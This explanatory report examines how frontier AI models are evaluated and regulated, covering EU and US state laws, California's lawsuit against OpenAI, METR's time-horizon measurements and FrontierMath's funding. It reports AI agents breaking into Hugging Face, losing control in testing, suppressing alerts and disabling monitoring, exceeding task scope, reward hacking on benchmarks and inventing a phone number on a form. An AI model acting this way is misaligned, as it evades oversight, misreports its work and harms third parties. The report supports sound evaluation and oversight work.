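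The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres work mainly for the government under long-term agreements, already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and do not depend on AI developers for money. Government officials would still make the final decision, as they do when they authorise cloud services for federal use. Six companies have separately promised to hire external auditors under the White House Accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), but those auditors would monitor the companies' models, not the government's test.

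The research centres would be more independent of developers than of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would appoint the centres as assessors and already pays for much of their work. They could be slow to challenge such an important customer. They could still find a broken task or an inflated score, since doing so carries little political risk.

The federation concedes that another assessor would take time and money. Repeating every model's test could use up much of a 30-day window. Checking the tasks and the scoring rule in advance would not use up that time, and it would address most of the worry about one agency both writing and marking the test. It would do little about the risk that a model performs badly because the testers had too little time with it.

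The federation also wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform. The partners' names could stay secret. A rural hospital could then find out whether it qualified and apply, even if the developer had never listed it as a customer.

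## Release rules in Europe and US states that rest on developers' own tests

The federal review of hacking ability is voluntary, and the government has withheld its rules. The European Union and three US states have passed binding, public laws on frontier models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028.

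Under all four laws, regulators rely mainly on tests that the developer chose and ran. The laws differ in how much of the evidence officials see, how soon they see it, and whether a test can supply a release criterion (a result or finding on which permission or a decision to release a model depends).

### The report that European officials receive

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it with up-to-date methods, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, but the Act doesn't name any tests.

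A developer can show that it meets these duties by following a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show that it complies with the Act some other way.

Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a framework covering four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and large-scale harmful manipulation of people. The developer itself defines levels of risk and decides which ones it would accept. It then tests the model and may go ahead with a release only if it judges the risks acceptable.

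The developer must also send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable, describe its tests and their results, and include random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. An official could use the samples to spot a grading mistake like the one in Anthropic's flight-booking test.

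The Model Report is due by the time the developer puts the model on the European market. A developer acting in good faith can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days after the deadline, so customers may have the model for three weeks before officials have all the evidence. The public may get a summary, but only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

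### Outside evaluators under the Code

Besides running its own tests, a signatory to the Code must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", a requirement quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The developer still hires the evaluators and arranges their access, but the AI Office receives any reports they produce along with the developer's own results.

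Under one of the Code's two exceptions, a developer can skip outside evaluation of a risk if the new model is at least as safe on that risk as one that has already been through the process. The developer makes this comparison partly with lightweight benchmarks, which is a weakness if they are saturated.

The other exception applies when a developer can't find qualified evaluators despite looking early, for instance through a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. This exception is reasonable, since few organisations can test a frontier model for weapons knowledge. But the developer itself judges whether a candidate is qualified and how much extra uncertainty to allow for.

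Even a qualified evaluator may see only part of what matters. Charnock and colleagues observe that outside evaluators have typically queried a version of the model through an API, the connection other software uses to reach it. They could measure what the model did when prompted but couldn't examine the systems in which the developer's own staff used it. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside the company.

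### What the Commission can do about a bad result

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand a developer's documents and any other information it needs to judge compliance (Article 91). If that isn't enough, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so (Article 92). It can require the developer to provide API access to the model or access to its source code.

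The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers apply mostly after release. A developer doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release a model, and officials don't have to finish reading the Model Report before customers start using the model. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after its own evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Still, European officials who distrust a developer's test can run another one. None of the four laws gives a US state an equally clear power to do that.

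### What California receives about internal use

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report with a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can remove trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

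The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Each developer chooses its own tests for such risks and decides what result would be unacceptable. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, but the law gives no official the power to block a model's release.

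Unusually, SB 53 also covers models that the public can't use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it proposes, a developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. The state learns something about unreleased models from these summaries, but an official who reads that a developer assessed a risk and found it low can't tell whether the test was any good.

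Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the same office, usually within 15 days. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025), the office is to publish annual reports from 2027 that combine the incidents and leave out names. The law defines these incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Without an injury, an incident counts if a catastrophic risk has caused actual harm, or if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore lose control of an agent that broke into another company's servers and not have to report it to the state.

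In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and a working group he convened developed the ideas behind SB 53.

### New York and Illinois

The original RAISE Act, passed by New York's legislature in 2025, would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced it with text close to California's. New York's version is stricter in some ways. A developer must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

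Illinois's SB 315 goes further on outside checks. Under the provisions that Charnock and colleagues quote, a large developer must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against those risks. It must also hire a third party every year to carry out "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section".

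| Law | Who chooses the test? | Who runs it? | Who sees the result? | Can a result stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer; the AI Office can choose its own | The developer and outside evaluators, with exceptions; the AI Office can also test | The AI Office gets the full report; the public may get a summary | Yes, under the developer's own criteria; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
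| California SB 53 | The developer | The developer, with outsiders if it chooses | The public gets a summary at release; the state gets confidential summaries on internal use | Only under the developer's own framework |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer | The developer, with outsiders if it chooses | The public gets a summary; the state gets incident reports | Only under the developer's own framework |
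| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer, with outsiders if it chooses | The public sees the framework; an auditor checks compliance each year | The yearly audit is not an approval step |

The state laws also face federal opposition. President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. An executive order can't repeal state laws, but the administration can challenge them in court.

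### Checking compliance and repeating a test

An auditor can confirm that a developer followed its own rules without learning whether the model is safe. A compliance auditor checks, for example, whether the developer ran a promised test before release, kept the records and applied the stated threshold. An evaluator who repeats the test finds out whether the model performs as the developer reported.

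A developer's framework might allow a release only if the model exceeds its authority in fewer than 1% of test runs. If the developer made 200 runs, found one failure and released the model, an auditor who read the logs would correctly conclude that the developer had complied. But a model that exceeds its authority in 2% of runs, twice the limit, would have about a 9% chance of failing at most once in 200 runs. If the developer ran the whole test three times and kept the best result, the chance of passing would rise to about 24%. An outsider who made 2,000 runs would almost certainly find a failure rate above the limit.

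The audit still has some value here, because an auditor with full records could discover that the developer had run the test three times. That would break a rule only if the framework, which the developer wrote, limited the number of attempts.

Many frameworks are too vague for an auditor to find a clear breach. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

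These scores are based on written frameworks, so a company might behave more or less carefully than its score suggests. The standard is also demanding for such a young industry, since a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would get only 54%. Some of the companies, including Anthropic, have since revised their frameworks.

Vague wording makes companies' frameworks hard to enforce. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and often left unclear who had the final decision. Several measured their risk relative to competitors, so a company could relax its safeguards because another's were weaker. If a framework says that the company will pause "as appropriate", an auditor can hardly prove that it should have paused. SB 53 lets the state fine a developer for breaking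 its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues say it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation.

### Who would have seen the GPT-6.1 Astra results

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of its flagship model. OpenAI said the model did not stay within the scope of its tasks, according to an earlier ITPro story linked from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A coding agent with this fault might have permission to edit one file but also change a server's settings to finish the job.

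OpenAI chose the test, ran it and stopped a release because of the result. No regulator in Europe or the three states would have had to approve that release. This is good evidence that a developer's own tests can restrain it, at least when it is already under heavy public pressure. OpenAI was under such pressure because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, two months earlier.

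Because OpenAI shelved the model, regulators also had little right to see the results. The AI Office receives a Model Report when a developer puts a model on the European market, and OpenAI never put this one there. Officials could have asked for the results under Article 91, but only if they knew about the tests. OpenAI could also have disputed the request, because the Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market.

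California's public report is likewise due only at release. A regulator was most likely to see the results in the confidential summaries on internal use. OpenAI should have sent the Office of Emergency Services a summary if its staff were using the model and it treated the tests as an assessment of catastrophic risk. On a quarterly schedule, a result that just missed the September summary would arrive at the end of December. The bad result would not normally have been a critical safety incident, because SB 53 excludes deception that a model shows in a test designed to bring it out.

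New York's law was not yet in force. In Illinois, an auditor might check whether OpenAI followed its framework in a decision of this kind, but the first audits are not due until 2028.

If OpenAI had gone ahead with a release on 15 October, Californians could have read a summary of its risk assessments that day. The AI Office would have received at least an interim report, and the full version would have been due by about 5 November. If the results had alarmed officials, the Commission could then have moved to restrict the model, which would already have been in use.

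Tying reports to release makes sense for risks that begin when customers get the model, but it works badly for loss of control, which can happen while the developer is still testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running on experimental models inside OpenAI. A company may also keep using a model internally after deciding not to release it. Of the four laws, only California's clearly keeps a regulator regularly informed of internal use, though New York's amended text closely follows California's.

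### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over how it tests its models. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state attorney general's office calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". The office alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, with safeguards deliberately removed, in an environment it had not properly secured or monitored. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies while assuring the public that its testing was safe.

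The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). A breach of another statute can count as unlawful, so the case could still involve SB 53.

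The older laws may simply offer better remedies. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines. The state is also asking for fines of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two named defendants would owe only $400,000 between them. The total could be much larger if the court counted misleading statements instead, or the people who saw them.

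Most of California's evidence against OpenAI seems to come from sources other than the reports that AI law requires. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the complaint draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, including incidents the company had begun to publish voluntarily. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) gives two examples. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

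The state attorney general's office opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month. During the investigation, OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. These incidents were not necessarily all attacks. The law can compel a company to answer a subpoena, but investigators have to know enough to send one. In this case, they were following up an attack that had been in the news since July.

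According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI disputes this account. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, had published detailed technical and independent reports, and had been singled out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

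Most of the 80 incidents may not have been reportable under SB 53, because its definition usually excludes a loss of control that injures nobody. The suppressed alerts might qualify if the agents deceived OpenAI and the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, but OpenAI would be the first to judge whether it met those conditions.

Using voluntary disclosures in a lawsuit could discourage companies from making them. Charnock and colleagues similarly note that developers may fear outside assessments will uncover legal problems. A wider duty to report incidents would reduce the effect on disclosure, because a company could no longer lower its legal risk by staying silent.

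Another lawsuit from the same month does use a legally required disclosure, but one required by securities law rather than an AI law. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of failing to control their models. They cite the registration statement for Anthropic's share offering, in which the company warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

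### Who should set the threshold

One argument for relying on developers' tests is that fixed public tests become unreliable over time. Legislators writing a coding benchmark into law in 2024 might well have picked SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI's audit discredited within two years. A developer can replace such a test in weeks, while a legislature may take years to amend a statute.

Developers also know their models best, including which prompts and tools bring out the most ability. Despite their criticism, Stelling and colleagues accept that leaving companies some discretion may be pragmatic while the technology is so uncertain.

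A developer can know a model's abilities without knowing what the model is doing. OpenAI was running a test of hacking ability at the time of the July attack. According to California's complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of the attack only days later, when the victim, Hugging Face, told it.

A threshold is also hard to enforce when one company sets it, runs the test and judges the result. A regulator who suspects that the judgment is wrong has nothing to compare it with. For example, Anthropic stated that AI had not yet doubled its pace of progress, and METR could question this only because Anthropic had shown it the private figures. Even honest staff who have worked on a model for months may interpret a borderline result as the one they hoped for.

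The argument about stale tests supports letting developers replace their tests, but gives little support to letting them be the only judges of the results. European law comes closest to separating the two jobs, because it provides for outside evaluators and gives the AI Office the power to test models. Using that power costs money and requires scarce experts. It would be cheaper for developers to file the test, the threshold and the planned number of runs with a regulator before testing starts, much as medical researchers register clinical trials. Officials could then tell if a developer had moved the threshold after seeing the score, even if they did not know how to build a hacking test.

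## METR's task-length measurements and the limits of outside research

A regulator who doubts a developer's test results can look for an outside measurement to compare them with. The best known is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR publishes its code and the results of its runs, so outsiders can check much of the analysis. But by spring 2026 METR's longest tasks were no longer long enough to measure the best models, and METR did not publish results from a suite with much longer tasks until November.

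### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first measures how long tasks take people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so a task with successful attempts of one hour and four hours counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its quality checks.

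METR then gives the model six attempts at each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. Anthropic's capability index uses the same kind of curve, but there the difficulty of a test comes from the models' own scores, and here it comes from the human times. If a task takes a person time *t* and the model's 50% horizon is *h*, then

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))),

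where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly 50%. For an invented model with a two-hour horizon and a *b* of 0.6, the curve gives 65% on one-hour tasks, 35% on four-hour tasks and 23% on eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be only 24 minutes.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't mean the model has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The contractors come to each task without background knowledge, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work for a new hire, not for someone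 who already knows the project.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the frontier horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Because METR released its data, outsiders could test how far such trends depend on METR's choices. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, added the uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts.

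Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of human time grows. He found that longer tasks are hardly any harder for models in the range from about 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both are tenfold gains, so a steady doubling time doesn't have to mean steady progress.

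### Running out of long tasks

Most tasks in the original suite took people eight hours or less. METR released a larger suite in January 2026, but its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers that winter, already describes the new suite as "nearly saturated". In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

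Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person that long. If a model solved three of the five, its true success rate on tasks of that length could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, the fitted curve crosses 50% beyond them, where METR has no data, so the horizon depends on the shape of the curve. With horizons doubling every four months, the range from 8.5 to 55 hours covers almost 11 months of progress.

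METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol varied even more. It was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. The highest estimate is 24 times the lowest, a difference equal to about a year and a half of progress at the same rate. A model can cheat by satisfying the grading program without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for this with AI tools and keyword searches, and several people review the suspicious runs. Even when they find cheating, they still have to decide how to score it. Scoring the run as a failure treats the model as unable to solve the task honestly, which may be wrong, but scoring it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do.

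### The November update

On 20 November METR published new results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. The work-week figure is second-hand and has no margin of error. A 40-hour week is also inside the range METR gave for Mythos Preview in May, so the figure doesn't show how far the frontier has moved since.

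Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. In one, they designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even so, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below" it. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on open-ended tasks to remain hard to establish.

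OpenAI has found a similar gap in its own work. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed on their own 46% of research tasks of two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours. Read as a time horizon, these figures would give a few hours instead of a week. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing.

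Some of the gap probably comes from how the two organisations count hours. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, who know the code, a task it counts as four hours might take one of METR's contractors a couple of days. Much of the gap would still be unexplained, and METR says that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. Naam is right at least that a horizon of a week doesn't mean an AI can replace a researcher for a week. But outsiders can't settle how large the gap is, because OpenAI chose the tasks, estimated the hours and judged the results. Naam had to leave Anthropic mostly out of his comparison because it hasn't released data of similar quality.

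### Obstacles that developers could remove

Outside researchers are limited partly by their access to models. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, several testers said they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. Researchers often share one connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit.

A full time-horizon evaluation needs about 1,000 runs and takes at least one to two weeks, partly because the software breaks and some tasks need repairs. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days and tested it on five tasks. METR called the evaluation preliminary. It worked unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Readers can't tell whether any edits corrected details or softened findings.

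Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes these problems to voluntary access. Companies choose whether to let evaluators test unreleased models, he told Axios, so "you have to stay on their good side." Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some critics doubt METR can be a check on Anthropic while it relies on the company's cooperation. METR twice published criticism of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026, which is some evidence against the strongest version of this worry. A university group without METR's standing might reasonably be more cautious and decide not to propose some studies, and nobody would hear about them.

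Companies' terms of service can restrict research even after a model is released. A researcher who tests whether a model will help with an attack may be breaking terms that every customer accepts, and could lose their account. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) ask developers for access before release and for legal safe harbours, which would protect outside evaluators who run such tests in good faith.

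Outside researchers may also be unable to check a published result because the developer has withdrawn the model. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR introduced its larger suite in January, it re-measured only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, while the rest were too far behind the frontier to matter or needed different software.

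Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, thinks even generous access just before release would come too late, because models can do harm before then, as in the Hugging Face attack. But testing during training would require developers to give outsiders access when they have the most to hide from competitors.

### Obstacles that access would not remove

Chan is only partly right to describe expensive benchmarks as "downstream" of the dependence on companies' goodwill. A developer could pay for the computing power, but a long test also requires paying people to write and attempt the tasks. If METR paid three people $100 an hour to attempt a two-hour task, timing it would cost $600. At the same rate, a 40-hour task would cost $12,000 and 50 of them $600,000, not counting the cost of writing the tasks or of failed attempts.

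AI companies don't control all the costs of testing hacking ability. A client asked Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, for a harder version of a popular benchmark in which models find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal told Axios that to do this responsibly he would have to buy information about such flaws. One can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments are among the other bidders. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million.

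The models' behaviour also makes measurement harder, because they cheat more often and increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Developers' behaviour distorted the results of METR's follow-up experiment on how much AI speeds up programmers. Some declined to take part, or kept certain jobs out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to do it without help. The jobs where AI helped most were therefore missing from the data, and METR now considers the method unreliable.

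More access would help outside researchers with short testing windows, usage limits, and unreleased or withdrawn models. It would do little about the cost of timing people on tasks or the difficulty of grading work that needs judgement. Developers face those problems too, but they have far more money and staff, and their own researchers can supply real tasks.

### A few long tasks studied closely

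One response is to run far fewer tasks. Kapoor and colleagues propose "open-world evaluations", in which researchers give an agent one or a few long, messy tasks, usually in the real world, and read the record of what it did. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a check that the user is human. In a benchmark, getting stuck on the same obstacle would count as a failure.

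For their first test, the researchers asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Besides the programming, which was the easy part, the agent had to set up security certificates, publish a privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and follow the review. It built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it 10 days later. The researchers stepped in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent had lost track of login details they had given it.

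A benchmark would have recorded this as one success. The logs showed that the agent made up a telephone number for Apple's form, though it had asked for help with the login details. It also found, unprompted, a cheaper way to check on the review, which cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3. The finished app had a sound switch that did nothing, but Apple's reviewers approved it anyway, so even real-world approval was a weak test of quality.

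The researchers had told the agent it was being evaluated. This matters less here than in a test of honesty, because an agent that gets an app published has shown it can do so. The made-up number is harder to interpret, because the researchers had also told the agent they would count avoidable requests for help.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. Kapoor and colleagues list the chance that agents will find answers online as a general weakness of tests with internet access, but these agents couldn't do so because the papers weren't public. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The agents would have passed a test that graded only the engineering. The papers' authors were well placed to spot poor research, though they may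 also have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also too few to estimate how often agents fail.

Studies like these are hard to compare because the same agent might succeed one day and fail the next. If agent A publishes an app and agent B doesn't, that is only weak evidence that A is better. Two agents that each succeed half the time would produce that outcome in a quarter of comparisons. A single success is also weak evidence of reliability, since even an agent that succeeds only 5% of the time will sometimes succeed on its first attempt.

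They are also hard to repeat. Apple may change its forms, and later agents may find an account of the experiment online. Human help varies between studies, and so does the cost, which ranges from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars in the examples Kapoor and colleagues survey. Often the only account comes from the people who ran the test. Releasing the logs, as Kapoor and colleagues did, lets others check the interpretation but not whether the agent would do the same again.

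### What a university group can still test

A university group can still show that a released model can do a particular task. The iPhone test cost about $1,000 to run, and setting it up took $50 and eight hours of staff time. Most research groups could afford this, and one well-documented success is enough to refute a claim that AI can't do a task.

Ranking the best models on long tasks is much harder. Researchers would need about 80 runs of each agent to have a good chance of telling one that succeeds 80% of the time from one that succeeds 60% of the time. At $1,000 a run, the comparison would cost $160,000. Kapoor and colleagues think better software could cut the cost of a run tenfold, but the group would still have to submit 160 trivial apps to Apple for review.

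Researchers can also test claims about the overall trend if someone else supplies the data. Fithian and ErnestScribbler used METR's published results to challenge its statistics without running any models. But ErnestScribbler could not rule out one possible bias, because only METR has the data to check it. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest contractors, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and the true trend could be faster than the published one.

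Outsiders have almost nothing to test when a model is unreleased. They can't measure Anthropic's Model 2. They also can't check OpenAI's 46% figure or METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled, though they can question the assumptions behind both.

Even for released models, the results come late. METR published its November update 59 days after Anthropic released Opus 5.5, although METR had tested that model before its release. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 45% in 59 days. A university group that took six months to run a study and get it through peer review would be describing models with about a third of the current horizon. Kapoor and colleagues tested Opus 4.6, but in the same paper they quote the system card for Mythos Preview, a much stronger model.

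The delay matters most for claims about what AI can't do yet. Kirgis and colleagues' finding that agents failed at open-ended research could be out of date within a few model releases, and checking it again would require finding new unpublished papers. The finding that an agent could publish an iPhone app is likely to last longer, because later models can presumably do so too. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple four weeks before they told the public, so that the company could prepare for large numbers of apps submitted by AI agents.

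## How FrontierMath, Chatbot Arena and ARC-AGI-3 depend on laboratories

A benchmark run by an outside group can still depend on the AI developers whose models it tests. OpenAI paid for the mathematics problems in FrontierMath and could read most of the answers. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, developers could try many versions of a model and publish the score of only one. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, one OpenAI model scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on whether it could use memory features that OpenAI had designed for it. Outsiders eventually learned about all three arrangements, but that did not always fix the problem.

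### Who paid for FrontierMath

Epoch AI, the research group behind the public capability index, announced FrontierMath in November 2024. It kept the problems private so that they would not end up in models' training data, and made them hard enough to occupy a specialist for hours or days. In December OpenAI said that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with 2% for earlier models.

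Around the same time, the public learned that OpenAI had sponsored the test. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this, and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch did not give the full terms until January 2025, in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the statements and solutions for all but a planned "holdout" of 50, for which it would get only the statements. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

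Many of the mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath's problems did not know who was paying for the work. The contractor who raised the issue in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* believed that most of them expected the questions and answers to stay fully private, with only Epoch running the test. Epoch hid the benchmark's content and published its design, as Truong and colleagues recommend, but one of the companies being tested could see the content.

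Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems, and OpenAI said it had not used them to guide o3's development. Both statements may well be true, but outsiders could not check them. A developer can also benefit from a test without training on it, for instance by using it to choose between two versions of a model. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought OpenAI had reported its score accurately. He added that Epoch "can't vouch for it until we independently evaluate the model", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The holdout needed for that evaluation was still unfinished.

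A holdout of 50 problems can reveal only a large advantage. Suppose a model scores 25% on the 250 problems that its developer has seen. The standard error of the difference between that score and its score on the holdout is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 250 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 50) ≈ 0.067,

or 6.7 points. By the usual 95% convention, the holdout score would have to be about 13 points lower, roughly half the original score, before anyone could conclude that access had helped. OpenAI also had the statements of the holdout problems, so its staff could in principle have worked out the answers.

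Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, Epoch's later set of unsolved problems, names its funder, Schmidt Sciences, in its first line. Disclosure improved Epoch's later work and helped readers interpret the o3 score. But it did not give OpenAI's competitors the same access to the original problems, and it could not show how much, if at all, OpenAI had benefited from its access.

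### Errors in 42% of the problems

In May 2026 Epoch reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). After people checked the flags, the final share of problems with errors was higher, at 42% (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). The corrected benchmark, released on 12 June, has 338 problems, 43 of them in Tier 4, the hardest level.

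Scores rose across the board after the correction, but the models' rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The errors would have mattered little to a buyer who used the old scores only to choose the better of two models, but they would have led a researcher to underestimate how much research-level mathematics AI could do.

Independent mathematicians could not look for these errors because the problems were secret. Still, publishing tasks doesn't guarantee that someone will check them soon. The faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified had been public for about 18 months before OpenAI's audit, and FrontierMath's errors lasted about as long.

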